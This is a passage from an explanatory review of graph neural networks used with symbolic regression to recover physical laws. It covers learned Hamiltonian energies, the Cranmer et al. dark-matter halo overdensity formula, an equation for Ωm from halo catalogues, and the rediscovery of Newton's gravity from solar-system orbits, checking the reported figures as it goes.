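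The standard network for springs in 2026 provides indirect evidence about the rest of a large message. Its two fitted components contained only Δy, yet it predicted accelerations in both directions with an average error of 0.24, compared with a standard deviation of 7.5. It needed information about the senders' x-positions to do this. The two fitted components do not appear to contain any, so that information must have been in the other 98. The 2020 R² values for standard networks also leave out the other 98 components.

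Accurate predictions don't establish whether the unfitted components contain the x-force or only the ingredients for computing it, because a message that copied the sender's mass and position would also allow them. A flexible decoder, such as another neural network, could compute the force from that copy, so its success would show very little. A linear decoder is more informative because it can only take weighted sums of the message's components. However, a weighted sum of 100 arbitrary functions may come close to the spring force, which changes smoothly with position. The 1/r² law is the better test because its sharp peak at short distances is much harder to approximate this way.

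Linear decoding also does not show whether the network itself uses the messages linearly. One test is to take two systems that differ in one sender and give the node function the average of their summed messages. If the node function is linear in the summed messages, its prediction will be the average of its predictions for the two systems.

The sender code (x, x²) from the derivation fails this test. Senders at 1 and 3 give a sum of (4, 10) and a pull of 1.11, and senders at 1 and 5 give (6, 26) and a pull of 1.04. The average of the sums is (5, 18), which the node function would decode as senders at about 0.84 and 4.16, with a total pull of 1.47. A linear node function would return the average of the two pulls, 1.08.

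This test needs no known force law and works for any message dimension. It could help to distinguish between the two explanations for why the large-message networks of 2019 failed on extra bodies. If the node function is linear for sums within the range it was trained on, the failure more likely comes from spare message components reaching values not seen in training than from physics hidden in the node function.

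## Can the same method recover energies instead of forces?

Many forces are the slope of an energy that depends on the particles' positions. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues used this relationship to build a second kind of graph network, which learns energies and derives the motion from them. They wrote that symbolic regression could extract the potential energy for all of their simulated systems, but they printed only one such formula, for charged particles, and no table of successes.

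### From an energy to a motion

The Hamiltonian, H, is a system's total energy written as a function of the particles' positions q and momenta p, where momentum is mass times velocity. Hamilton's equations turn this one quantity into the motion of every particle:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here ∂H/∂q is the rate at which H changes when one position changes and everything else stays fixed. The first equation gives a particle's velocity and the second gives the force on it. For gravity with the gravitational constant set to 1,

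H = Σᵢ pᵢ²/(2mᵢ) − ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ mᵢmⱼ/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

The first sum is the kinetic energy. The second is the potential energy, halved because it counts every pair twice.

In the three-body example, the bodies are at rest, so the kinetic energy is zero. The pair energies are −6 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and about −5.37 for B and C. If A moves 0.01 towards B, the A–B energy falls to about −6.061 and the A–C energy hardly changes, so H falls by about 6.06 per unit of distance. With smaller steps, this figure approaches 6, the x-force on A found earlier.

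An energy is also easier for a formula search to find than a force, because it has no direction and a lower power of r. Counted as in the 1/r² list, a constant times m₁m₂/r has a complexity of 8, whereas a message that mixes m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³ has a complexity of 18 with both terms written out.

### One number per particle and one per pair

*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) had already trained a neural network to output an energy by fitting that energy's derivatives to data. A graph version from the same year summed vectors describing the particles and used another learned function to turn the sum into one energy, so a researcher could not read off a separate energy for each pair of particles.

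Cranmer and colleagues removed the last learned function and called the result a flattened Hamiltonian graph network. Its total energy is

H = Σᵢ H_self(vᵢ) + Σ H_pair(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where the second sum runs over connected pairs. H_self and H_pair are two neural networks that each return a single number. Software differentiates the total, Hamilton's equations give the predicted motion, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The training data contain no energies. The design assumes that the total splits into single-particle and pair terms, so it has no place for an energy that depends on three particles jointly.

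Energy is a single number in both two and three dimensions, so the message dimension is set to 1 from the start and the network needs no L1 or KL penalty to find it. The paper's supplement still describes a penalty on H_pair, because H_pair can include energy that belongs in H_self. With four particles, for instance, each particle is the receiver in three ordered pairs. If H_pair includes p₁²/(6m₁), a third of the receiver's kinetic energy, and H_self returns zero, the total energy and all the predictions are still correct. A search on H_pair would then have to separate potential from kinetic energy. Penalising large values of H_pair encourages the network to put the kinetic energy in H_self. Cranmer and colleagues do not give the strength of this penalty.

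### The recovered charge potential

For charged particles, the search returned

H_pair ≈ 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The expected form was a·q₁q₂/r plus any function of the charges and masses. The first term has the correct form. The last three terms contain no position or momentum, so their derivatives are zero and they don't affect the motion.

The pair term also contains both charges. A force network can apply q₁ in the node function, after summing the messages, which may be one reason the L1 networks failed on charges. The Hamiltonian network only performs a fixed differentiation after the sum, so q₁ has to appear in the pair term.

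The coefficient a is harder to explain. Unlike a node function, which can rescale a message, differentiation carries any error in the energy's scale into the force. The simulator gives each pair an energy of q₁q₂/r. If the network splits this equally between the two directions of a pair, a should be 0.5, about 260 times the recovered value. Taken literally, the formula gives a repulsive force of 0.0038 instead of 1 between two unit charges at distance 1.

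Cranmer and colleagues do not comment on the difference. They may have rescaled the data before training. If they did not, the network learned a force so weak that its predictions would be little better than predicting no force. The published result supports the form of the charge law but not its strength.

### How to check an energy

For forces, Cranmer and colleagues could fit each message component to the true force and report R². This is unreliable for energies because the learned formula can contain terms that don't affect the motion. Suppose half of the pairs are at distance 1 and half at distance 2, with random charges of +1 and −1. Fitting the recovered formula to the true potential q₁q₂/r then gives an R² of only about 0.08, mostly because of the term −0.00143q₁. Adding q₁ and q₁q₂ to the fit would solve the problem here, but another network could learn any other function of the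 charges and masses. The researchers concluded that they had to rely on symbolic regression to check the energy.

Another way is to differentiate the learned pair energy with respect to position and compare the result with the true force. Differentiating removes the extra terms and any kinetic energy that H_pair has absorbed.

In 2022, Han and colleagues tested a second version of their network, which returns one number per pair, adds up the numbers for each particle, takes the negative derivative with respect to that particle's position and divides by its known mass. This version has no H_self, so kinetic energy cannot end up in the pair term. They subtracted each pair's predicted energy at the start of a simulation from its later predicted energies and compared these changes with the true ones. Any term that depends only on charges and masses cancels, because these stay constant during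 a simulation.

This version predicted accelerations about as well as their force version and recovered the energy changes well. The equation still allows the network to add a term that depends only on the sender's position, because it differentiates only with respect to the receiver's position. Such a term would usually make a pair's energy differ between its two directions, but Han and colleagues found the two energies close to equal.

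They also gave a network with a free node function a one-component message. It predicted accelerations much worse than the same network with as many message components as the force has, and its messages did not match the energies. This is expected because one number is too few to specify a net force, and an ordinary node function receives only the sum of the messages, not its slope. On simulated liquid argon with 258 atoms, this network's acceleration error was more than a hundred times that of their own energy version.

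Differentiation also affects the choice of network. The edge functions of the 2020 force networks used units called ReLUs, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its derivative is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. Han and colleagues therefore used SiLU, a smooth alternative, instead of ReLUs to learn energies.

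Even energy changes cannot always be recovered. In the 2020 supplement, the potential for the short-range cutoff is 0 below a distance of 2 and (r − 1)² beyond it, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. The accelerations come from the slopes on either side, so the jump doesn't affect them. A continuous energy that is 0 inside the cutoff and (r − 1)² − 1 outside fits them equally well, although it is 1 lower than the simulator's potential at every distance beyond 2.

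### Prediction errors

The errors of the Hamiltonian network and the L1 network differ more than Cranmer and colleagues suggest when they describe the two networks' accuracy as comparable on all the data.

| System | Hamiltonian | L1 | Hamiltonian error ÷ L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, plane | 55 | 52 | 1.1 |
| Charge, space | 3.5 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Damped spring, plane | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
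| Damped spring, space | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Short-range cutoff, plane | 0.075 | 0.044 | 1.7 |
| Short-range cutoff, space | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 1/r, plane | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.6 |
| 1/r, space | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.3 |
| 1/r², plane | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1/r², space | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Spring, plane | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.4 |
| Spring, space | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.1 |

The Hamiltonian network does better than the L1 network in five of the twelve systems. Its error is a ninth of the L1 network's for springs in space, but almost four times as large for charges in space. The steepness of the energy at short range cannot be the only reason for the larger error, because the 1/r² law has an equally steep energy and the Hamiltonian network does better on it in space.

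The gap for damped springs is small even though damping removes energy and a Hamiltonian that does not change with time keeps the total energy constant. The simulator produces the drag by differentiating a term proportional to position times velocity, and a network scored only on accelerations can learn the same term and predict the drag correctly. The other Hamilton equation would then give wrong velocities, so a low acceleration error does not show that this network has found a true energy.

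### Later Hamiltonian graph networks

Bishnoi, Bhattoo and colleagues combined Hamiltonian graph networks with symbolic regression in *Discovering Symbolic Laws Directly from Trajectories with Hamiltonian Graph Neural Networks* (2023). *Learning the Dynamics of Physical Systems with Hamiltonian Graph Neural Networks*, a workshop paper on the same network, tests it on springs, pendulums and gravitating bodies. Without further training, the network also worked on systems about a hundred times larger than its training systems and on new combinations of springs and pendulums. This is a much harder version of the 2019 test with extra bodies, but it measures predictions, not whether the learned energies are correct.

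More recent papers change other parts of the procedure. *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* (2026) deals with systems in which nobody knows which particles interact. Its network starts with random connection strengths and learns them together with the energy. Sunder, in *Learning Verifiable Mathematical Laws for Scientific Agents via Graph-Hamiltonian World Models*, keeps the connections known and splits the energy into particle and pair terms, as in 2020. When each term is a weighted sum of functions chosen beforehand, ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large weights, can find the weights directly. With p_v functions per particle and p_e per pair, the number of weights is

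P = (number of particles) × p_v + (number of pairs) × p_e

With four particles, six pairs and five functions for each particle and pair, P is 50. The statistical part of Sunder's error guarantee shrinks roughly as √(P/n), where n is the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. But the researcher must put the right functions on the list, whereas symbolic regression can build them from simpler operations.

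In *Rapid Training of Hamiltonian Graph Networks Using Random Features*, Rahma, Datar and colleagues trained such networks 150 to 600 times faster than with 15 standard optimisers, at comparable accuracy. At that speed, researchers could easily repeat each experiment from many random starts, which would show how much the errors in the table above depend on chance.

### A pair energy from total energies

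The most precise recovered energy comes from a network trained on energies instead of motion. Chen, Bauchy and colleagues (2025), in *Using graph neural network and symbolic regression to model disordered systems*, simulated 128 identical atoms with the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard model of atoms that attract at a distance and repel at close range. In their units, two atoms a distance r apart have energy 4(1/r¹² − 1/r⁶).

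They recorded 7,000 arrangements of the atoms, each with its total potential energy but no pair energies, and trained on 70% of them. The network learned only the edge function, which had about 609 weights, and output half the sum of all the messages. On the remaining arrangements, the typical error per atom was 0.028, or about 1.4% of the average energy per atom.

Chen and colleagues then ran PySR on the messages, with distance as the only input. They made separate searches for arrangements below and above the glass transition temperature, at which the cooling liquid becomes a rigid, disordered solid. The cold data gave

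3.958(1 − r⁶)/r¹²

which is the correct law with a coefficient 1% too low. The hot data gave

0.0095 − 4.105/(r⁶ + 0.860r + 0.860/(r⁶ − r))

Evaluating both formulas shows where the second one fails.

| Distance | True energy | Formula from cold data | Formula from hot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.12 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| 1.5 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.31 |

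The hot formula is accurate from the energy minimum at 1.12 outwards but makes the repulsion at shorter distances far too weak. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close pairs in the hot data. Temperature may not be the whole cause, because the box had a fixed size and hotter atoms collide harder, which should bring some pairs closer together. Each search used fewer than 20,000 pairs, roughly as many as two arrangements contain, so the error could also depend on which pairs were sampled. The chosen formula had the highest selection score in both searches, so the score did not reveal that the hot formula was wrong at short range.

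## What did the method find in dark-matter simulations?

In the experiments on forces and energies, the researchers could check every formula against a known law. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known formula: estimating how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, using the other clumps nearby. They presented the result as a new formula for cosmology. It predicts better than the formula they designed by hand, but its main feature seems to be a radius they chose when they set up the problem.

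### Halos and overdensity

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Gravity has pulled much of it into clumps called halos, where ordinary gas collects and forms stars. Cosmologists simulate this process by tracking how a huge number of dark-matter particles move under gravity. They then list the mass, position and velocity of each halo that has formed.

The network's task was to predict the overdensity at the centre of each halo,

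δ = (ρ − ρ̄)/ρ̄

where ρ is the density of matter around that point and ρ̄ is the average density of the simulation. An overdensity of 0 means average density, 1 means twice the average, and −1 means empty space. The density is smoothed, so it describes a wide region around the halo and not a single point. Cranmer and colleagues chose a smoothing radius of 20 distance units, each about 3 million light-years.

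The network receives a single static snapshot and predicts one number per halo, the overdensity. Gravity produced the snapshot, but no known law gives the overdensity from a list of halos, which leaves out all the matter between them. With no true force to compare the messages with, it is impossible to compute an R² like those in the force experiments. The only remaining evidence is the prediction error and whether the formula makes physical sense.

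Masses add up as forces do, so the earlier derivation still suggests what the messages might contain. A natural message would be a single number, the mass that a neighbouring halo adds to the smoothed region.

### One component out of a hundred

The data came from Quijote, a public collection of dark-matter simulations. Cranmer and colleagues used the final time step of one simulation, which represents the present day and contains 215,854 halos. They linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other, which gave 30,437,218 links, counting each direction separately. Dividing the links by the halos gives 141 neighbours per halo, but they report 71, about half that, as if they had counted each pair only once.

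The network for the dark-matter simulations had 100 message components and the same L1 penalty as in the force experiments, but 500 units per hidden layer instead of 300. After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², and the other 99 all had standard deviations below 10⁻⁸.

The dark-matter result is the paper's clearest example of the penalty alone determining the message dimension. It is also an easier case than a force, because a positive number such as a mass has no direction, so splitting it between components doesn't lower the penalty.

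Cranmer and colleagues then used random pairs of halos to fit a formula to the remaining message component, and fitted another formula to the node function. They combined the two formulas and refitted all the constants to the original data, because errors from the two fits would otherwise add up.

### The formulas and their errors

They repeated the whole analysis without the halo masses and compared both results with two simpler formulas. In the table, M is a halo's mass, s its speed, u the relative speed of two halos, and r the distance between them.

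| Formula | Predicted overdensity of halo i | Sum over neighbours j | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | C₁ | none | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | C₁ + (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)eᵢ | eᵢ = Σ Mⱼ, within 20 units | 0.121 |
| New, without mass | C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃eᵢsᵢ) | eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + uᵢⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇) | 0.120 |
| New, with mass | C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ) | eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇) | 0.0882 |

The best constant is 0.415, so a typical halo lies in a region about 40% denser than average. Adding up the mass within 20 units gives an error 71% lower than the constant's. The new formula with mass has an error 27% lower than the hand-designed formula's.

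Some of that improvement may come from the new formula's greater flexibility. It has seven adjustable constants, including some that set the radius, while the hand-designed formula has three and a fixed radius. Seven constants are too few to cause much overfitting with over 200,000 halos, but Cranmer and colleagues tested only one hand-designed formula, and one with a few more terms might have closed part of the gap.

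The formula without mass does as well as the hand-designed one, which needs masses. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that relative speed serves as a proxy for mass, because heavier objects accelerate their surroundings to higher speeds. They consider this useful because velocities are easier to observe than masses. However, the formula uses velocities in all three dimensions, and telescopes normally measure only the component along the line of sight.

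It's also unclear how much the speeds contribute. A neighbour with no relative speed still adds C₄ (1.54) to the numerator of its fraction, so the formula partly counts halos. Comparing the formula with a plain count of the halos within 20 units would show what the speeds add, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

### A sphere with a nearly sharp edge

Cranmer and colleagues explain the formula that includes mass by saying that closer halos should matter more, so the sum "scales inversely with distance". The printed constants give a different relationship. The last row of this table is calculated from the other rows.

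| Constant | With mass | With mass, fitted without the densest halos | Without mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | −0.156 | −0.149 | −0.199 |
| C₂ | 3.80 | 3.77 | 1.31 |
| C₃ | 0.0809 | 0.0789 | 0.027 |
| C₄ | 0.438 | 0.442 | 1.54 |
| C₅ | 7.06 | 7.09 | 50.165 |
| C₆ | 15.5 | 15.5 | 18.94 |
| C₇ | 20.3 | 21.3 | 13.21 |
| **Half-weight radius** | **0.0710** | **0.0707** | **0.0710** |

A neighbour's weight in the sum is 1/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇). At short distances the second term is negligible and the weight is 1/C₅. The weight falls to half of this when the two terms are equal, which happens at

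r = C₅^(1/C₇)/C₆.

For the formula with mass, the radius is 7.06^(1/20.3)/15.5 = 1.101/15.5 = 0.071. The other two versions give almost the same radius, although the constants in the formula without mass look very different.

The large exponent C₇ makes the weight drop abruptly at this radius. The next table gives weights relative to a very close neighbour, and its last column shows a Gaussian with the same half-weight radius for comparison.

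| Distance ÷ half-weight radius | With mass | Without mass | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

A neighbour at half the radius counts as much as one right beside the halo, while a neighbour 20% beyond the radius hardly counts. The formula therefore roughly adds up the halos inside a sphere, as the hand-designed formula does.

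The size of the sphere is unclear because the paper doesn't give the unit of r in the fitted formulas. It can't be the unit used for the links, because 0.071 of that unit is only about 200,000 light-years, much less than the usual distance between neighbouring halos. Nearly all the weights would then be close to zero, and the formula would return −0.156 for almost every halo.

Cranmer and colleagues may have standardised the positions by dividing them by their standard deviation, a common step before training. Quijote's standard boxes are 1,000 units wide, which is consistent with the number of links. If the halos were evenly spread, 141 neighbours within 50 units would imply a box about 930 units wide, and clustering makes the true box larger. Positions spread evenly over 1,000 units have a standard deviation of 1,000/√12, or about 289 units, so a radius of 0.071 would correspond to 20.5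 units, close to the smoothing radius of 20.

This conversion is an inference from the printed numbers and does not appear in the paper, but a rough check supports it. For the hand-designed formula to predict the typical overdensity of 0.415, the total neighbouring mass must be about 8.6 in the paper's unlabelled mass units. For the new formula to predict the same value, the mass plus 0.438 times the number of halos must be about 15.3. If both formulas cover the same sphere, it contains about 15 neighbours. Evenly spread halos would put 9 of the 141 neighbours within 20 units, and clustering raises that number, so 15 is plausible, though a slightly larger sphere would also fit.

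If the radius is about 20, the network probably found the region over which Cranmer and colleagues had smoothed the density. That would be a success for the method, because the links extended to 50 units and nothing in the inputs singled out 20. But the formula's most distinctive feature would then reflect how they defined the target, and we would learn little from it about how dark matter behaves.

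The radius can't explain why the new formula beats the hand-designed one, which already used 20. With a sharp edge, the new formula simplifies to

δ ≈ −0.156 + (M + 0.438N)/(26.8 + 0.57Mᵢ)

where N is the number of neighbours in the sphere and M is their total mass. The hand-designed formula uses M but not N. Take a halo of mass 0.5 with 15 neighbours whose masses total 8. The hand-designed formula predicts 0.39 and the new one 0.38. If the same total mass is divided among 20 neighbours, the hand-designed formula still predicts 0.39, while the new one predicts 0.46.

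Counting halos as well as mass makes sense because the list contains only clumps large enough for the simulation to identify, and each probably has unlisted matter around it. Twenty medium halos may therefore indicate more surrounding matter than a few heavy ones with the same total mass.

The role of the halo's own mass, Mᵢ, is harder to understand. Cranmer and colleagues write that the formula captures the known tendency of heavier halos to live in denser surroundings. But Mᵢ is in the denominator, which works against this tendency because a heavier halo with the same neighbours gets a lower prediction. Raising Mᵢ from 1 to 10 reduces the neighbours' contribution by about 16%. In the hand-designed formula, the same change increases it by about as much. Heavier halos can still get higher predictions on average if they have more neighbours.

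### Halos denser than the training data

Cranmer and colleagues also tested whether the formula works outside the range of the data used to find it. They removed all halos with an overdensity above 1, about 20% of the total, and repeated the training and the formula search on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants to the remaining halos and tested both the network and the formula on the removed halos.

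| | Error on the training halos | Error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the training halos, the formula's error is 28% higher than the network's. On the denser halos, the network's error more than doubles, while the formula's rises by only 10%. The formula is clearly better on the denser halos, although the network doesn't fail completely, since its error of 0.142 is small for overdensities above 1.

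The constants help explain this. Leaving out the densest halos changes the half-weight radius by less than 1% and the weight given to the number of halos, C₄, by about 1%. The relation between a halo's neighbours and its overdensity therefore seems to be much the same in dense regions as elsewhere. A formula that adds up neighbours can still describe it in denser regions, whereas the training data did not constrain the network there.

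One of the seven constants is redundant, so some of the agreement between the two fits isn't evidence. Doubling C₂ and C₃ while halving C₅ and slightly reducing C₆ leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine C₂ and C₅ separately, yet the two fits give 3.80 and 3.77 for C₂, and 7.06 and 7.09 for C₅, probably because both started from similar values.

The test doesn't show why the formula did better. The paper gives no error for the network on new halos within the training range, so some of the increase from 0.0634 to 0.142 could be ordinary overfitting, which would appear on any new halos, however dense. Testing the hand-designed formula on the denser halos would also have been useful. If it stayed accurate there too, the advantage would come from simple sums over neighbours in general and wouldn't depend on extracting a formula from a network.

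The denser halos also come from the same simulation as the others and formed under the same cosmological settings, and many are probably neighbours of halos in the training set. The test covers one split of one simulation with one trained network, so it can't show how the formula would perform in a universe with, say, a different amount of matter.

One reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues objected that it claimed better generalisation without testing this on the simulated particles. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers said that a test was unnecessary there because the method had recovered the true law, which would have zero error for any number of bodies. The exact law would have zero error, but the recovered formulas had fitted constants and sometimes lacked a displacement, so theirs would not be zero. The dark-matter result is therefore the paper's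 only direct comparison of a formula and its network outside the training range.

### Did astronomers follow it up?

The NeurIPS reviewers said little about the astronomy. One reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues praised the new formula's potential but admitted lacking the expertise to evaluate it. Another mistakenly called the subject "dark energy" and complained that the paper had not introduced the problem well enough. A third found the generalisation test exciting and knew of no earlier work that had used neural networks and symbolic regression to look for new physical laws and treated the results as serious candidates.

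Cranmer and colleagues promised a detailed interpretation of the formula in a future astrophysics study. Later cosmology papers cite their work, including *Where are all the dark galaxies?* (2025), which is about predicting the locations of halos and galaxies from their bright neighbours, but citing the work does not test the formula. To find out whether it describes more than one simulation, someone would need to fit its constants on one Quijote simulation and apply them unchanged to others, with different smoothing radii. If the half-weight radius changed with the smoothing radius, this would confirm that the cutoff comes from the definition of the target.

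### An equation for the amount of matter in the universe

Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to another cosmology problem in *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues*. They used it to estimate Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter. They trained a graph network on 1,000 simulations with values of Ωm between 0.1 and 0.5. Each simulation box was about a fortieth as wide as the Quijote box. The inputs were the halos' speeds and relative positions, but not their masses.

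Their network has one more stage than the networks in the force experiments. The edge function computes messages between halos less than 1.35 megaparsecs/h apart, a cutoff that Shao and colleagues chose by tuning. (A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years, and h is about 0.7.) The node function turns each halo's summed message into new values. The network then adds these values over all halos, and a third function converts the totals into an estimate of Ωm.

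Shao and colleagues limited the messages and the node values to two components each, because every component needs its own formula. The choice of two had no theoretical basis. The reduction raised the average relative error only slightly, from 5.6% in an earlier, larger network to about 6%.

They used PySR to find five formulas: two for the messages, two for the node values and one for the final estimate of Ωm. Together, the formulas had an error of 6.7% on halos from simulations not used in training. For comparison, always guessing the same value would give an error of at least 38% over this range.

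The message formulas are not exactly what the search produced. The originals contained arbitrary combinations of the two halos' speeds, and Shao and colleagues rewrote them to depend only on the difference between the speeds. The rewritten formulas were simpler and also more accurate. One of them is

|1.62d + 0.45| + 1.98d + 0.55

where d is the halo's speed minus its neighbour's, divided by 129 km/s. Above d = −0.28, this equals 3.60d + 1.00. Below that point it equals 0.36d + 0.10, exactly a tenth as much. A leaky ReLU, a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed number such as 0.1 instead of returning zero, has this same shape. The search may therefore have recovered a piece of the network's own construction instead of a relation between halos.

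Shao and colleagues suggest a physical explanation that they call speculative. Large relative speeds may indicate strong gravity and so give the network an indirect measure of mass. This resembles the explanation for the 2020 formula that omits mass, but that formula uses the relative speed of two halos, while the formula here uses the difference between their speeds. Two halos moving directly toward each other at 300 km/s each have a relative speed of 600 km/s, but the difference between their speeds is zero.

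The formulas worked about equally well on halos from simulations run with other codes, including some that use different numerical methods for gravity. This is much broader evidence than the single simulation used in 2020. Shao and colleagues then applied the formulas to galaxies in simulations that also include gas and stars. Both the network and the formulas with their original constants failed on these galaxies. Shao and colleagues therefore refitted the speed scale, originally 129 km/s, for each set of simulations and got values from about 100 to 147 km/s. After refitting, the average errors ranged from 4% to 16%.

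Shao and colleagues conclude that the equations extrapolate better than the network in this case, but they describe retuning only the equations. The retuning also used the true values of Ωm, which astronomers don't have for the real universe. The lowest error, 4%, is for a set of simulations that all have an Ωm of 0.3, so adjusting one constant could bring the average prediction close to the right answer. They leave how to set this constant for real data to future work.

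The formulas also failed in a way that resembles the 2019 tests with extra bodies. The training catalogues contained between about 1,000 and 6,000 halos. The predicted Ωm was often too low for catalogues with fewer galaxies than this, and often too high for those with more. Excluding such catalogues reduced the largest average error from 16% to 12%. The final formula depends on sums over every galaxy, so its predictions can change with the number of galaxies even when Ωm stays the same.

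## Does the method work on solar-system data when the masses are unknown?

The networks of 2019 and 2020 received every particle's mass as an input, but astronomers can infer a planet's mass only from how it moves other bodies. In 2022, Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on the orbits of the Sun, planets and moons without giving it any masses. The network learned the force and the masses together, and symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network. However, the design constrained the messages much more than the earlier experiments did, and the orbits came from a gravitational model.

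### Thirty-one bodies

The data cover the Sun, the eight planets and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg, from January 1980 to January 2013. They came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that supplies positions and velocities for solar-system bodies. Lemos and colleagues took a snapshot every 30 minutes and calculated accelerations from the changes in velocity. They used the first 30 years, about 526,000 snapshots, for training and the last three years for validation.

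Each message has three components, as the force does. The network has the design described earlier. It uses equal and opposite messages for each of the 465 pairs, and it divides by one learned number per body instead of applying a node function. If the network predicted perfectly, these numbers would be the true masses relative to the Sun's.

### Numbers of very different sizes

Io, a moon of Jupiter, accelerates about 100,000 times as strongly as Neptune. With an ordinary squared error, a 1% error in Io's acceleration would count as much as an error in Neptune's of 1,000 times its true value. Lemos and colleagues therefore divided each squared error by the square of the true acceleration, so that the same percentage error counted equally for every body.

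They also changed the coordinates. The edge function receives each displacement as two angles and the logarithm of the distance, and returns each force as two angles and the logarithm of its size. The network stores the learned masses as logarithms too. This prevents very large and very small numbers from disrupting the training, but it also makes the law much easier to learn, because in logarithms Newton's law is a plain weighted sum:

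log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

At every training step, Lemos and colleagues rotated the whole system by a random angle in three dimensions. The planets orbit in nearly the same plane, and Uranus and Neptune do not complete an orbit in 30 years, so without the rotations the network could have learned a force that depends on direction. They also added noise to the inputs.

Training often got stuck. A good run ended with a loss of about 0.05, and Lemos and colleagues restarted any run that stopped above 0.5. They collected results from ten random starts, more than the single networks used in 2020. Because of the restarts, these results show how much successful runs vary, but not how often training succeeds.

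### The recovered law

Lemos and colleagues report an acceleration error of about 0.2% on the validation data. They define this error as an average of squared relative errors, so the accelerations are wrong by about 4.5%.

For the formula search, they gave PySR 500 randomly chosen pairs that the network had not trained on. The inputs were the learned masses, the three displacements and the distance, and the search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. PySR tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the highest selection score was

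**F** = −G M₁M₂**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies and G is a fitted constant. This is Newton's law.

The choice of formula may rest on few pairs of bodies. PySR minimised the squared error of the forces, without the weighting used in training. The Sun pulls Jupiter about 12 times as hard as it pulls Earth, so a given percentage error for Jupiter adds about 140 times as much to the total as the same percentage error for Earth, and most pairs of moons add almost nothing. But Lemos and colleagues also computed three years of orbits from each leading formula, and Newton's law gave the lowest error. That check covers all the planets and does not depend on the selection score.

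### Which masses can the orbits reveal?

The learned masses were much less accurate than the law. Lemos and colleagues give an average error of about 9.1%, but this is almost certainly the error in the logarithms of the masses. *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, lists a learned value for every body. Here are ten of them, with the ratios calculated from the logarithms.

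| Body | True mass (log₁₀, Sun = 0) | Learned mass (log₁₀) | Learned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | −3.02 | −3.03 | 0.98 |
| Earth | −5.52 | −5.50 | 1.05 |
| Titan | −7.17 | −7.25 | 0.83 |
| Miranda | −10.49 | −10.51 | 0.95 |
| Moon | −7.43 | −8.29 | 0.14 |
| Mars | −6.49 | −8.99 | 0.003 |
| Mercury | −6.78 | −10.05 | 0.0005 |
| Venus | −5.61 | −9.60 | 0.0001 |
| Nereid | −10.81 | −7.52 | 2,000 |
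| Phoebe | −11.38 | −6.42 | 91,000 |

Over all 30 bodies in the list, the average error of the logarithms is 10.5%, close to the 9.1% reported in 2022. Because of Phoebe, the average error of the masses themselves would be hundreds of thousands of per cent. For a body with a typical logarithm of −8, an error of 9.1% means the mass is wrong by a factor of about 5.

Under Newton's law, a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from the motion of other bodies. This explains the large errors for bodies such as Phoebe, a small and distant moon of Saturn that barely affects the motion of others. Even a mass 91,000 times too large would change Saturn's acceleration by only about 0.5%, far less than the network's typical error.

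Lemos and colleagues measured each body's influence by adding up the gravitational potential (GM divided by distance) it produces at all the others and averaging over time. On a logarithmic scale, this influence had a correlation of −0.64 with the error in the mass, so the masses of more influential bodies tended to be more accurate. The measure is crude, though, because it gives Venus nearly 200 times the influence of Miranda, a small moon of Uranus, yet in the 2021 list Miranda's mass is 5% off and the mass of Venus is wrong by a factor of about 10,000. Miranda's pull is visible in the motion of nearby Uranus, while Venus has no moons and noticeably affects only the Sun.

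Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses and G again. The average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. For a mass whose logarithm is −8, a 1.6% error in the logarithm changes the mass by a factor of about 1.3. The correlation with influence strengthened to −0.87.

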